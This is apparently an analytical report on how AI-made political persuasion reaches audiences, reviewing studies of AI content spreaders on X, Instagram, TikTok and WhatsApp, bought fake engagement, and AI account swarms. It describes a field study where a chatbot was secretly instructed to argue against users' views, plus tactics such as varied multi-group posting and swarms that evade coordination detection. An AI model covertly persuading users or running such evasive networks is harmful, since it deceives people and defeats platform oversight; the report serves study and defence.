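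An AI-written post that people forward has the smaller of these effects, because everyone gets the same text, with no reply to their objections. Who sends it may partly offset this difference. A copy from a sister or a neighbour carries some of that person's credibility, and according to the debater study, messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Neither experiment tested this, because the participants and their partners were strangers.

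Forwarding and hubs have a smaller effect than conversations but make up for it with very cheap exposure. At $50 per thousand views, 100,000 views would cost $5,000. The owner of a channel whose posts already get 100,000 views pays nothing for them, or for the additional exposures when readers forward a post. Getting 100,000 people into a conversation at $2.39 each would cost $239,000, for an effect about one and a half times as large in a survey.

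Removing a large channel takes away its owner's free exposure, so the owner must buy views, rebuild the audience or do without. This affects AI-written posts as much as human-written ones, because both need readers. It doesn't change the cost of a conversation that software starts without a channel.

### The argument that distribution is the bottleneck

People have long used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI will not change political misinformation much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that distribution is the hard part of an influence operation, and that AI lowers the cost of creating misinformation but not of distributing it.

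Their evidence is a collection of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, compiled by the magazine WIRED. Half involved no attempt to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar with actors, voice impersonators or photo editors would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In a collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election, misleading material made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-made content.

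They also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People seek out claims that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake is good enough for them. More misinformation would compete for the same readers' attention, and most of those readers are already convinced. False stories were already cheap and plentiful before AI, and many went unnoticed, so AI can add little.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some messages reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens or hundreds of times as persuasive as average ones. The experiments above fit this pattern. Conversation is about one and a half times as persuasive as a static message, the newer models are one and a half to two and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement, and AI is nearly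 three times as persuasive as a survey worker. A campaign would gain more from a channel with a hundred times the audience than from any of these improvements.

The argument works well for pictures, videos and posts that many people see. A few hundred dollars is very little to spend on something with a million viewers but a lot for a message meant for one village or one WhatsApp group, so the low cost of the 2024 fakes does not show that generation was cheap for small audiences. The estimates also leave out conversation, where the labour of replying used to cost more than finding the person to persuade.

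### The reply: AI makes labour cheaper

Critics of the bottleneck argument can accept that distribution is scarce and still expect AI to matter, because AI makes it cheaper for a campaign not just to write but also to answer people, translate, find out which messages work and keep its accounts active.

The best evidence is on conversation. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of a liberal judge. The group said over 10,000 replied. Vector Political, a firm that runs similar campaigns, said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both come to about one conversation for every 100 people or texts, a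 rate similar to that of the Meta advertisement that offered $1.

AI doesn't seem to have made people more willing to reply, but it lets a campaign answer everyone who does. Spending ten minutes with each of 10,000 people takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly 40 people working full time for a week, which is more people than many groups could have found. If a text cost 2 cents to send, sending enough texts to get one conversation would cost about $2. Human labour could easily double or triple that cost, while AI adds a few cents.

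Translating a message well can matter much more than improving its argument, because a message has no effect on someone who can't read it. Russian operations and other state-backed campaigns already use AI to translate their material and produce it faster, according to SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe. Tailoring messages to each reader seems less valuable, since giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points to its effect in the 2025 experiments.

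Testing replies before sending them has a larger effect, at least for weaker models. In the same experiments, the researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o. The small model can run on a laptop, so no company could cut off an operation that used it. Models that large companies had already refined gained only about 0.6 points.

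The evidence on account upkeep is weakest, because none of these experiments measured it. To look real, an account has to post regularly, reply to people and stay consistent, and someone has to do that work for every account. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people's news habits and opinions to change little, but they think AI will have some of its largest political effects by making production and monitoring easier for groups with few resources.

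Part of the disagreement is about what exposure cost consists of. With advertisements, it is a price for attention, which AI has no obvious way to lower and which more bidders might even raise. In messaging apps, much of the cost is the labour of finding groups, joining them, forwarding the message a few chats at a time and replying to suspicious members. Software could do most of this with little human time. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes creation getting cheaper while opportunities for distribution grow.

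Cheaper labour does not give readers more time, though. If every campaign runs a thousand accounts, each account gets a smaller share of readers' attention.

### Which parts of the argument the 2026 results support

The best test so far of whether AI can reach people with persuasion on its own is a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

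Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how much opinions vary between people. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to it never encountered the subject. This was after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app because too few users were being exposed. When the chatbot did raise the subject, a passing remark was a much weaker treatment than a discussion. Among people who heard its argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated shift was only 0.068, about a fifth of the shift from the open conversation.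 Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The setting favoured persuasion in some ways, because the researchers paid users to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which they expected opinions to move easily. But they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a company could have trained its model to be more persuasive. The chatbot also waited for an opening, so the result may not apply to an account that starts conversations about politics.

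Together with the other 2026 experiments, this supports the claim that persuasion is limited mainly by exposure. AI's advantage over experts was measured in paid participants who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which people rarely do by choice. But the results contradict the idea that AI is no more persuasive than humans once someone is listening. The claim that AI leaves the cost of exposure unchanged has been tested much less. The experiments test it for advertisements, texts and a chatbot's own users, but not for large numbers of accounts working through groups and comment threads.

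An audience of believers may still be worth reaching, because AI can persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked people in Britain to sign real petitions. In the second, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Eight persuasion strategies all worked, with effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and the researchers suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

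The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. Readers of a fringe channel may already agree with its views and still be the people most easily moved to act. Removing the channel could then prevent more action than attitude change. However, the experiment tested conversations, and a post in a channel would probably have a weaker effect.

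## Who spreads AI-made content now

AI-made images, videos and posts are now common enough on open social networks for researchers to study who spreads them. The most detailed studies cover X (formerly Twitter) around the 2024 US election, when AI tools were much weaker than today's. A minority of users shared most of the AI-made material, but they were a far larger share than the 0.3% of voters who shared most of the fake news on Twitter in 2020. Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted people, and part may come from mistakes in identifying AI content.

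### AI-made tweets and images in the 2024 election

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, searched for AI-made material in 24.7 million tweets about the US election, posted by 3.1 million users from July to September 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each image was AI-generated, and trained a smaller model to recognise AI-written tweets. By these tests, AI had made 12.3% of the images and written 1.4% of the tweets. About 23% of users who posted images had posted at least one AI-made image, while 5.5% of users who posted text had posted an AI-written tweet.

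They also report that 10% of "image sharers" accounted for 80% of the AI-made images, and 3% of "text sharers" for 80% of the AI-written tweets. It isn't clear which groups these percentages refer to. A reader could easily take the 3% to be a share of people who posted at least one AI-written tweet, because the paper calls those people "AI text sharers".

The 3% must be a share of all 3.1 million people who posted text, not just those who posted AI-written tweets. The paper reports that about 171,000 people posted about 339,000 AI-written tweets. If 3% of these people (5,100) had posted 80% of the tweets, the other 166,000 would have posted the remaining 68,000, which is less than one each. But everyone in this group posted at least one. The same check on the images shows that the 10% is a share of everyone who posted an image.

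If the last 20% of the AI-written tweets came from people who posted one each, about 103,000 other people posted the remaining 80%. They were 3.3% of everyone who posted text, which rounds to the published figure, but 60% of the people who posted any AI-written tweets. The table compares these results with the study of fake-news links on Twitter by Baribi-Bartov and colleagues.

| Material | Accounts behind 80% of it | As a share of the wider group | As a share of people who posted any |
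|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written tweets, 2024 | about 103,000 | 3% of users who posted text | about 60% |
| AI-made images, 2024 | about 38,000 | 10% of users who posted images | about 43% |
| Links to fake-news sites, 2020 | 2,107 | 0.3% of a panel of registered voters | under 17% |

The middle column is a poor basis for comparison because the 2020 panel included voters who never tweeted about politics, while the 2024 dataset contains only people who posted about the election. If the 2024 dataset also included people who didn't post, the 3% and the 10% would be lower by an unknown amount.

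The last column gives a fairer comparison, though still an imperfect one, because the 17% is a share of people who posted at least three fake-news links. The share among those who posted at least one must be lower. By this measure, sharing of AI-made content was much less concentrated than sharing of fake news. People who posted AI-written tweets posted two on average, and to stop 80% of those tweets, a platform would have had to act against about 50 times as many accounts as for fake news.

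Some of this flatness probably comes from the sampling. Chen, Ye and colleagues used an existing dataset of tweets that matched chosen keywords, and it presumably contains only some of the election tweets from those three months. Someone who posted 50 AI-written tweets might appear in it with two or three and look much like everyone else.

### What detector mistakes do to these figures

Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.96 on test sets that were half AI-made and half human-made. F1 combines the share of AI-made items a detector catches with the share of items it flags that are AI-made, and a perfect score is 1. But people write nearly all the tweets on X, so even a low error rate on human tweets produces many false alarms.

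If the text detector wrongly flagged 1% of human tweets and missed 7% of AI-written ones, it would also score 0.96. Humans would then have written about 246,000 of the 339,000 flagged tweets (73%), and AI would have written only 0.4% of all the tweets. The real share of human tweets wrongly flagged may be well below 1%, but the prevalence figure alone is compatible with any rate up to about 1.4%, at which every flagged tweet would be a mistake.

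Detector errors affect the estimate for images less because more of the images are AI-made. If the image detector was wrong 4% of the time on both AI-made and human-made images, about 30% of the flagged images would be false alarms and the true share of AI-made images would be about 9%. The error rate could be higher on campaign material, because the researchers took their human-made test images from a large general collection, and heavily edited political pictures may be easier to mistake for AI.

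False alarms also make sharing look less concentrated, because they are spread over everybody who posts. Users in this dataset posted an average of eight tweets each. If everyone had posted exactly eight and the detector had flagged 1.37% of tweets at random, about 10% of users would have had at least one flagged tweet. Some people post far more than others, so that share would be lower, perhaps not far from the 5.5% the researchers found. It could therefore be that most of the users who appear to have shared AI-written text were flagged by mistake, and that a much smaller group really used AI a lot.

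Better detectors would need better training data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) calls the lack of data reflecting how people really use AI a critical problem, since most datasets consist of text that researchers generated themselves. Chen, Ye and colleagues made theirs this way, by giving models real tweets from 2020 and asking for new ones in the same style. Someone who has a chatbot polish a tweet they wrote, or who runs a network of accounts with carefully designed personalities, will produce different text.

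Estimates for other platforms from the same period are also low. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that classed about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 as AI-generated. It also cites crowdsourced data in which AI-made pictures made up less than 0.5% of Reddit's image posts through late 2023. All of these numbers are probably far too low for 2026.

### The accounts whose AI-made posts got the most retweets

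Chen, Ye and colleagues also looked for superspreaders. They used the same h-index as DeVerna and colleagues but counted tweets with AI-made content instead of links to untrustworthy sites. They took the top 1% of reasonably active sharers, which gave 175 accounts for text and 128 for images.

These accounts differed from the supersharers of 2020, who were mostly people retweeting by hand. The AI superspreaders scored significantly higher than other AI sharers on Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Their scores clustered around 0.2 and 0.6, and researchers usually treat a score above 0.5 as a sign of automation. The group therefore seems to have included some ordinary enthusiasts and a sizeable number of automated accounts, especially among those posting images. Botometer could score only accounts created before May 2023, so the newest ones, which might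 include many bots, are missing.

About 83% of the image superspreaders paid for X Premium, compared with about 35% of the ordinary users who shared AI-written text. Premium gives an account priority in replies and search results, so subscribers paid for some of their visibility. Popular accounts may also be more likely to subscribe.

More of the image superspreaders were on the right (64 accounts) than on the left (24), and 40 showed no clear affiliation. The text superspreaders were almost evenly split. AI-written text made up less than a fifth of the tweets from most accounts that shared it. Suspending those accounts would mostly have removed human writing, a drawback that the removals described earlier also had.

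### Misleading posts that X users flagged

Researchers can avoid using AI detectors by relying on people who have already judged a post. On X, users can attach a Community Note to a post they consider misleading, and everyone can see the note if enough people with differing views rate it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines the 82,076 posts that received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. The researchers used a language model to find notes that described the post as AI-generated, which identified 6,024 posts (7.3%).

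The AI-made posts came from smaller accounts, with an average of 596,041 followers, compared with 881,884 for the other misleading posts. These accounts were also about 16 months newer. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that platforms looking for AI-made misinformation should not rely mainly on account size.

That is reasonable advice, but an account with 600,000 followers is still a hub by ordinary standards. The average may also not reflect the typical account, because a few enormous accounts can dominate it. One post from an account with 100 million followers would raise the average for 6,024 posts by about 16,600 followers. Most of the accounts could have had only a few thousand followers.

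AI-made misinformation also averaged fewer flagged posts per author, 1.44 compared with 2.43 for other misinformation. This suggests that AI-made misinformation comes from a wider set of people, but sample size could explain some or all of the gap. There were more than 12 times as many posts with other misinformation, and a smaller sample is less likely to include several posts by the same person.

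A smaller sample of posts tends to contain fewer posts per account. Suppose the roughly 31,000 accounts that posted the other misleading posts had two or three flagged posts each. A random sample of 6,024 of those posts would average only about 1.06 per account. Accounts with dozens of flagged posts would raise that number, so the right benchmark for the AI-made posts lies somewhere between 1.06 and 2.43, the average for all the other misleading posts. The AI-made posts averaged 1.44 per account, which is inside that range. AI-made misinformation on X may have come from a wider set of accounts than the rest, but these averages can't establish it.

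The AI-made posts got 17% more reposts and 40% more impressions (views) than the other misleading posts. After the researchers adjusted for follower count, topic, use of pictures or video, and other features, the differences were 16% for reposts and 12% for impressions. The adjustment matters because 87% of the AI-made posts had media attached, compared with 70% of the others, and posts with images or video got many more reposts.

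All of these posts were unusually visible. The whole collection drew more than 168 billion impressions, about 2 million per post, and the AI-made posts account for about a tenth of the total. Posts that few people see are unlikely to get a note. This selection effect may also explain part of the AI-made posts' popularity. They were more often entertainment (19% against 10%), and the model rated 77% of them as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others. If users write notes on obvious jokes only after the jokes have spread widely, the AI-made posts in the sample would be more viral than the rest even if AI gave them no advantage.

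The study would also miss any AI-made picture convincing enough that nobody recognised it, because the picture would be in the wrong category or absent from the data. The findings therefore describe only the AI-made content that people caught.

### Instagram's leading accounts

On Instagram, the leading accounts used AI more than others did. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Meme Is the Message*, analysed 239,526 images about the US election from April to August 2024. They identified 139 leading accounts, each in the top 50 for number of posts, total likes or average likes per post. About 8.4% of the images from these accounts were AI-made, compared with 5.2% across the whole dataset.

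After adjusting for follower count, Chang and colleagues found that plain AI-made images got fewer likes and comments than other images. Memes got more, whether or not AI had made them, and AI-made memes got an additional boost. They concluded that AI helped to produce images rather than distribute them, and that a person still had to choose an image and put it in a form others would recognise.

This can be consistent with the result from X, where AI-made posts were more viral, because the two studies made different comparisons. Drolsbach and colleagues compared AI-made misinformation with other misinformation, while Chang and colleagues compared AI-made images with every kind of election image, including news photographs of politicians. An AI-made picture could easily be more viral than the average false post and less viral than the average election picture.

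The Instagram figures also depend on an automated detector. In a manual check of 500 images, the study's automated labels, which covered topics as well as AI origin, were right 85% to 92% of the time. That accuracy is low for a category that makes up about 5% of the images. If the detector makes more mistakes on memes and polished graphics, the difference between 8.4% and 5.2% could partly reflect the kinds of images that leading accounts post.

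### Networks of AI accounts on TikTok

More recent evidence comes mainly from TikTok, where journalists and researchers have found groups of accounts that post little except AI-made videos. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes the newsletter Faked Up, counted about two dozen accounts that posted videos with AI-generated voices of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, 404 Media reported. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* covers 354 accounts whose posts included sexualised images, fake medical advice and racist material. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 accounts on TikTok and Instagram that pushed divisive videos about the US–Canada trade war to Canadians from August 2026.

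| Source | Accounts | Posts | Total views | Views per post | Views per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | about 24 | 400 | over 700 million | about 1.75 million | about 29 million |
| AI Forensics | 354 | over 43,000 | over 4.5 billion | about 105,000 | about 12.7 million |
| Bridgman and colleagues | at least 293 | 3,201 | 22.1 million | about 6,900 | about 75,000 |

Views per post differ by a factor of about 250 between the top and bottom rows. The Trump and Musk videos were vaguely motivational, and many of their viewers may have had no interest in politics. The trade-war network was the most clearly political of the three and had by far the smallest audience. The figures are view counts, so the number of different people is lower, perhaps much lower if the same users watched many of the videos.

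The trade-war network used deepfakes of real influencers, some of them Canadian. Its operators used footage of the influencers' faces, added AI voices and altered their lip movements to match scripts, many of them written by AI. Bridgman and colleagues conclude that the operators are almost certainly outside North America. The network's activity began during tense trade talks and a series of votes, including an election in Quebec.

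A single operator may have run all 293 accounts, but the videos were spread widely across them. Each account posted only about 11 videos on average, so removing ten typical accounts would have removed about 3% of the videos. By contrast, the Kosovo group in the Facebook study reached its large audience with six fake accounts and one page. A platform can remove a large network all at once after it has linked the accounts. A list of the busiest or most-followed accounts would be much less useful, because the network may have no account that stands out.

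The same problem could arise with the pro-Trump accounts that the New York Times found on TikTok. The newspaper began tracking them in January 2026 and had counted at least 304 by April, some of which have since disappeared, according to its report, republished in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). The accounts featured AI-generated influencers, typically good-looking men and women, who talked about subjects such as abortion and the war in Iran. A Purdue University lab found a dozen more on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security firm Alethea found nine on YouTube, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*.

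President Trump reposted some content from at least one of these accounts, distributing it much as a popular channel does on Telegram. An account with a tiny audience can reach millions of people through one such repost. It's unclear how many of the other accounts got similar help, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people saw them.

AI can also write material that people then perform. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on a business that used paid actors and AI writing to make nearly identical, sensationalised videos attacking Democrats, which reached millions of viewers. A detector that looks for artificial faces would miss these videos, so a study of who spreads AI-made content might count the actors as human originators even though AI wrote their material.

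### Whether the known operations are typical

Covert influence operations, which hide who runs them, have usually got much less attention than the popular TikTok accounts. Graphika, a social network analysis company, reviewed nine that used AI and found that they attracted little engagement. This fits the argument that producing content cheaply isn't enough to attract an audience.

Clumsy operations are probably overrepresented among those that have been exposed. Investigators often find a network because its accounts reuse scripts, post at the same times or make visible mistakes, and careful operators do less of this. An AI company can look for operations among its own customers, but it can't see operations that run a downloadable model on their own computers. The low engagement of exposed operations is therefore weak evidence about what a competent operator could achieve.

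The popular accounts have the opposite bias. People noticed the Trump and Musk videos because they were popular, and nobody collects the thousands of AI accounts that posted for a month and got 40 views a video. An average over either collection would therefore mislead. The trade-war network is perhaps a more useful case, since it was neither a failure nor a sensation. It got 22 million views in about three months, fewer than the accounts in 404 Media's count got from 13 average videos.

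How investigators catch an operation also affects what we can learn from it about hubs. They are likely to find a hub if they trace a popular post to its source, and a network of small accounts if they search for accounts with matching behaviour. Neither method produces a fair sample of the routes that AI-made content takes.

### Viral messages on WhatsApp in India

The comparison matters most on messaging apps, but the evidence there is much more limited. The earliest useful figure comes from Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a study of about 400 WhatsApp users in three Indian villages who donated messages from more than 1,000 groups. Garimella examined over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times between August and October 2023, and fewer than a dozen (less than 0.6%) were AI-made.

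Nearly all of the AI-made items were images or videos. Some were deceptive, such as pictures presented as showing a new railway station in Ayodhya, and others were propaganda, such as a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Garimella found no AI-written text, but notes that this may be because AI-written Hindi is hard to recognise or because few people were producing it in 2023.

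He argues that AI was not an important election tool in India because the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) already had a large organisation for making and distributing content on WhatsApp. On this view, AI would add most to the power of groups that already have such a network. He also thinks AI could help new parties compete. Removing the BJP's distributors would affect both its AI-made and human-made material, but a new party that used AI in place of a network would have few distributors to remove.

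Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* quotes Garimella's estimate that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen during the 2024 Indian election was AI-generated. Most of the false pictures and videos were "cheapfakes", made by simple editing or by putting a misleading caption on real footage. A WhatsApp tipline where Indians could send suspicious material received fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio added, according to the World Economic Forum (2024).

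AI-made material has become more prominent since then. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News checked 39 prominent AI-generated images and videos in 2025, compared with seven in 2024. These counts don't measure prevalence, because fact-checkers choose what to check and may have become more interested in AI. In 10 of the 39 cases, established distributors (political parties, politicians or news media) were among those who spread the material as real.

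A larger study of the 2024 election provides no newer estimate of AI's share, because Nemani and Garimella (2026) did not label whether AI had made the messages. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, they collected over 5.5 million WhatsApp messages from 4,818 groups in Uttar Pradesh between April and September 2024. About 1% had the "Forwarded many times" label. They labelled messages for topic, misleading claims, hate speech and several other things.

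It adds a better picture of the messages that AI-made content competes with. People forwarded video far more than text. About 10% of political videos had the label, compared with 1.1% of political text messages. AI-written text was therefore in the format least likely to spread far by forwarding, at least in 2024. AI-made video doesn't have that disadvantage, and has since become much cheaper and more convincing.

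What spread on WhatsApp was also closely tied to television. Nemani and Garimella matched WhatsApp messages to 45 stories from popular news programmes, and on average 28% of the messages about each story had been forwarded many times. They don't claim that television caused the forwarding, since broadcasters and WhatsApp users could have been responding to the same events. But much of the most widely forwarded material may already have reached a mass audience elsewhere, which would make it harder for an unknown producer to compete, with or without AI.

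Messages on each subject were also concentrated in a minority of groups. About 15% of the groups, or roughly 720, produced 90% of the political messages. Sexual content was an extreme case, with about 22% labelled "Forwarded many times", mostly because of six very active groups that specialised in mass distribution. Removing a few groups like these would have a large effect if AI-made videos spread through them, but not if ordinary family and neighbourhood groups each received a few of the videos.

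### What a fair comparison would need

No published study seems to have compared how AI-made and human-made content spreads through the same chats on a messaging app. Researchers would need to know which messages AI had made, who first posted them and who forwarded them, and compare them with human-made messages on the same subjects and in the same formats. Format matters because an AI-made video may well spread more widely than a human-written paragraph for reasons unrelated to AI.

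Telegram is a promising place to trace AI-made content to its source, since forwarded messages usually carry the identifier of the original chat. But identifying AI-written text is harder there than on a site with long posts. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), which covers Telegram and Reddit, avoids direct claims about whether AI wrote particular messages, partly because existing detectors are brittle and short, noisy messages are hard to classify. It would be easier to start with pictures and videos.

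A study that looks only at heavily forwarded messages, as the 2023 study in India did, would miss AI-made arguments spread across many differently worded posts, even if it could detect AI-made content perfectly. Suppose an operator used software to write 500 versions of the same argument and posted each version once, in a different group. No version would earn the "Forwarded many times" label, and a researcher counting forwards would find no superspreader. If each post had 50 readers, the argument would still have produced 25,000 exposures.

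## Ways to reach people without a large channel

An operator who posts 500 versions of an argument in 500 groups does not need a superspreader, but does need accounts that can join those groups and stay in them. Other routes often require a company's software to recommend the post, or a company to sell ad space or answer a user's question. These requirements limit how many people each route can reach and determine who could shut it down.

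### Recommendation feeds

When people see only posts from accounts they follow, an account needs many followers to reach a large audience. TikTok instead fills its main feed with posts it predicts each user will watch or react to, many of them from accounts the user doesn't follow, and other platforms now have similar feeds. If a video's first viewers watch to the end, TikTok tends to show it to more people, so even a new account can reach a large audience.

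When a few videos get most of the views, people who can post a lot have an advantage. Suppose one video in 1,000 gets a million views and the rest get almost none. Someone who makes ten videos by hand has a 1% chance of at least one hit, while someone whose software makes 2,000 has an 86% chance. The advantage would be smaller if the software's videos were worse, or if the platform held back near-copies.

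The trade-war network described earlier averaged about 6,900 views per video, apparently without a large account. This suggests that it reached many small audiences rather than having a few hits.

This route is limited because people watch only so many videos a day, and each extra video competes with the others. The company that runs the feed has nearly complete control over what it shows. TikTok could change its ranking to cut the audience for a whole category of video without finding the accounts behind it, provided its software could tell those videos from the rest.

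### Advertisements and bought engagement

Advertisers pay a platform to show people their message, so they need money and an account that the platform accepts. The best recent evidence on both comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga that tests platforms' defences almost every year. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the test from September to November 2025.

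The researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. For X, they bought an ordinary fake account and set it up for advertising themselves. They used the accounts to advertise AI-generated posts on non-political subjects. The ads got 206,234 views for €130, or about 63 cents per thousand, which is roughly a quarter of the lowest price in the Google data cited earlier. The price may be so low because the ads went to people other advertisers didn't want, or to people who scrolled past. The ads got only 200 likes, about one per 1,000 views.

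Platforms usually require more from political advertisers, such as proof of identity, so a covert political campaign would probably pay more to advertise. The networks in the 2020 Facebook study hardly used paid ads.

The researchers also bought *engagement* (likes, comments, shares, views and followers from fake accounts) from ten sellers for 126 posts on seven platforms. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views. The centre reports a total cost of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item, but it gives the same total for the advertising test, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. The price can't be far off, though, because the researchers paid the ten sellers about $230.

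| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Bought engagement still there after four weeks | Bought comments that arrived under ads, as a share of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 340% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 0% |
| X | 82% | 43% | 25% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 21% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | not tested |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | not tested |

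The centre gives two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. On Instagram, the sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as the researchers ordered.

Platforms have improved, removing half of the fake accounts on average, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. But removing an account doesn't always remove its activity. VKontakte, a Russian social network, took down nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place.

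Replacement accounts are also cheap on some platforms. A thousand new fake accounts cost about €8 on Instagram, compared with €715 on VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take higher prices as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts harder to create.

A like from a fake account doesn't itself reach a real person. Bought engagement helps only if the platform's software treats it as a sign of popularity and shows the post to more people, or if readers see the numbers and conclude that others agree. The researchers measured whether the engagement arrived and how long it lasted, so their test can't show how many real viewers it brings.

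Fake accounts can also comment under posts that already have an audience. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, analyzed 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025. It judged about 800 of them (22%) to be fake, though outsiders can't easily check this figure because it depends on Cyabra's own system. Cyabra also describes a general shift from fake accounts that mostly promote one another to AI-written comments under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians.

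AI-generated comments do depend on high-reach accounts, since a reply under a journalist's post reaches the journalist's readers. But removing the journalist's account would be absurd, because the journalist has done nothing wrong. The only sensible responses are for the platform to act or for the journalist to moderate the replies.

### Swarms of AI accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) makes the best-known case that AI could supply enough small accounts to reach a large audience. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

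When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human staff, who cost money, work slowly and can try only so many variations. Software would relax all of those limits.

They then argue that people form opinions partly from what those around them seem to believe. A thousand accounts that appear independent could create a false impression of agreement in several communities at once. The accounts wouldn't need to be prominent. They could work at the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins, which fits the simulations of complex contagion described earlier.

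The Russian example is weaker support than it looks, however. If 1% of users saw most of the material, the operation had trouble reaching anyone else. Posting more to those users would not have helped, and more accounts help only if they reach new people.

In the worked example, a message from an ordinary account reaches about three people once the network's hubs are gone. If 10,000 AI accounts held ordinary positions in such a network and posted every day for a month, they would produce about 900,000 exposures. But nearly all of these would go to the same 30,000 people, who would each see about 30 posts. Reach grows with the number of accounts that have real contacts, and a newly bought account has none. Repetition might still matter if attitudes spread by complex contagion, because the 30,000 could hear the same view from several apparently separate sources.

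There is little evidence that such swarms exist. Schroeder and colleagues present their claims about harm as conditional, and they document more ordinary cases, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns and fabricated news outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which covers African countries, reports that the components are emerging but that nobody has proved wide use of fully autonomous networks. It also distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from human-led campaigns that use AI to write, which would exclude most of the operations known so far.

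AI-run botnets already exist, according to work that *TeleTwin* cites, and detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy when researchers tried them on a simulated AI-run botnet. In the NATO centre's test, software wrote posts, made matching pictures and published them on every platform without human help after the initial setup. But the accounts didn't adapt to readers or build relationships, which is harder than producing posts and is what the argument relies on.

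Coordination can reveal an AI swarm, as it does other networks, but AI can vary the wording and timing of posts, which weakens the usual signals. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unlikely patterns, with public audits, but they concede that attackers will learn to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns, whose posts also come in bursts. Only the platforms can do this monitoring well, because outsiders lack data such as logins.

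### The Reddit experiment

Internet forums are full of people who want replies, and a commenter with no followers can reach them by replying to their posts. Researchers at the University of Zurich reached people this way on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Someone who reconsiders awards the commenter a mark called a "delta".

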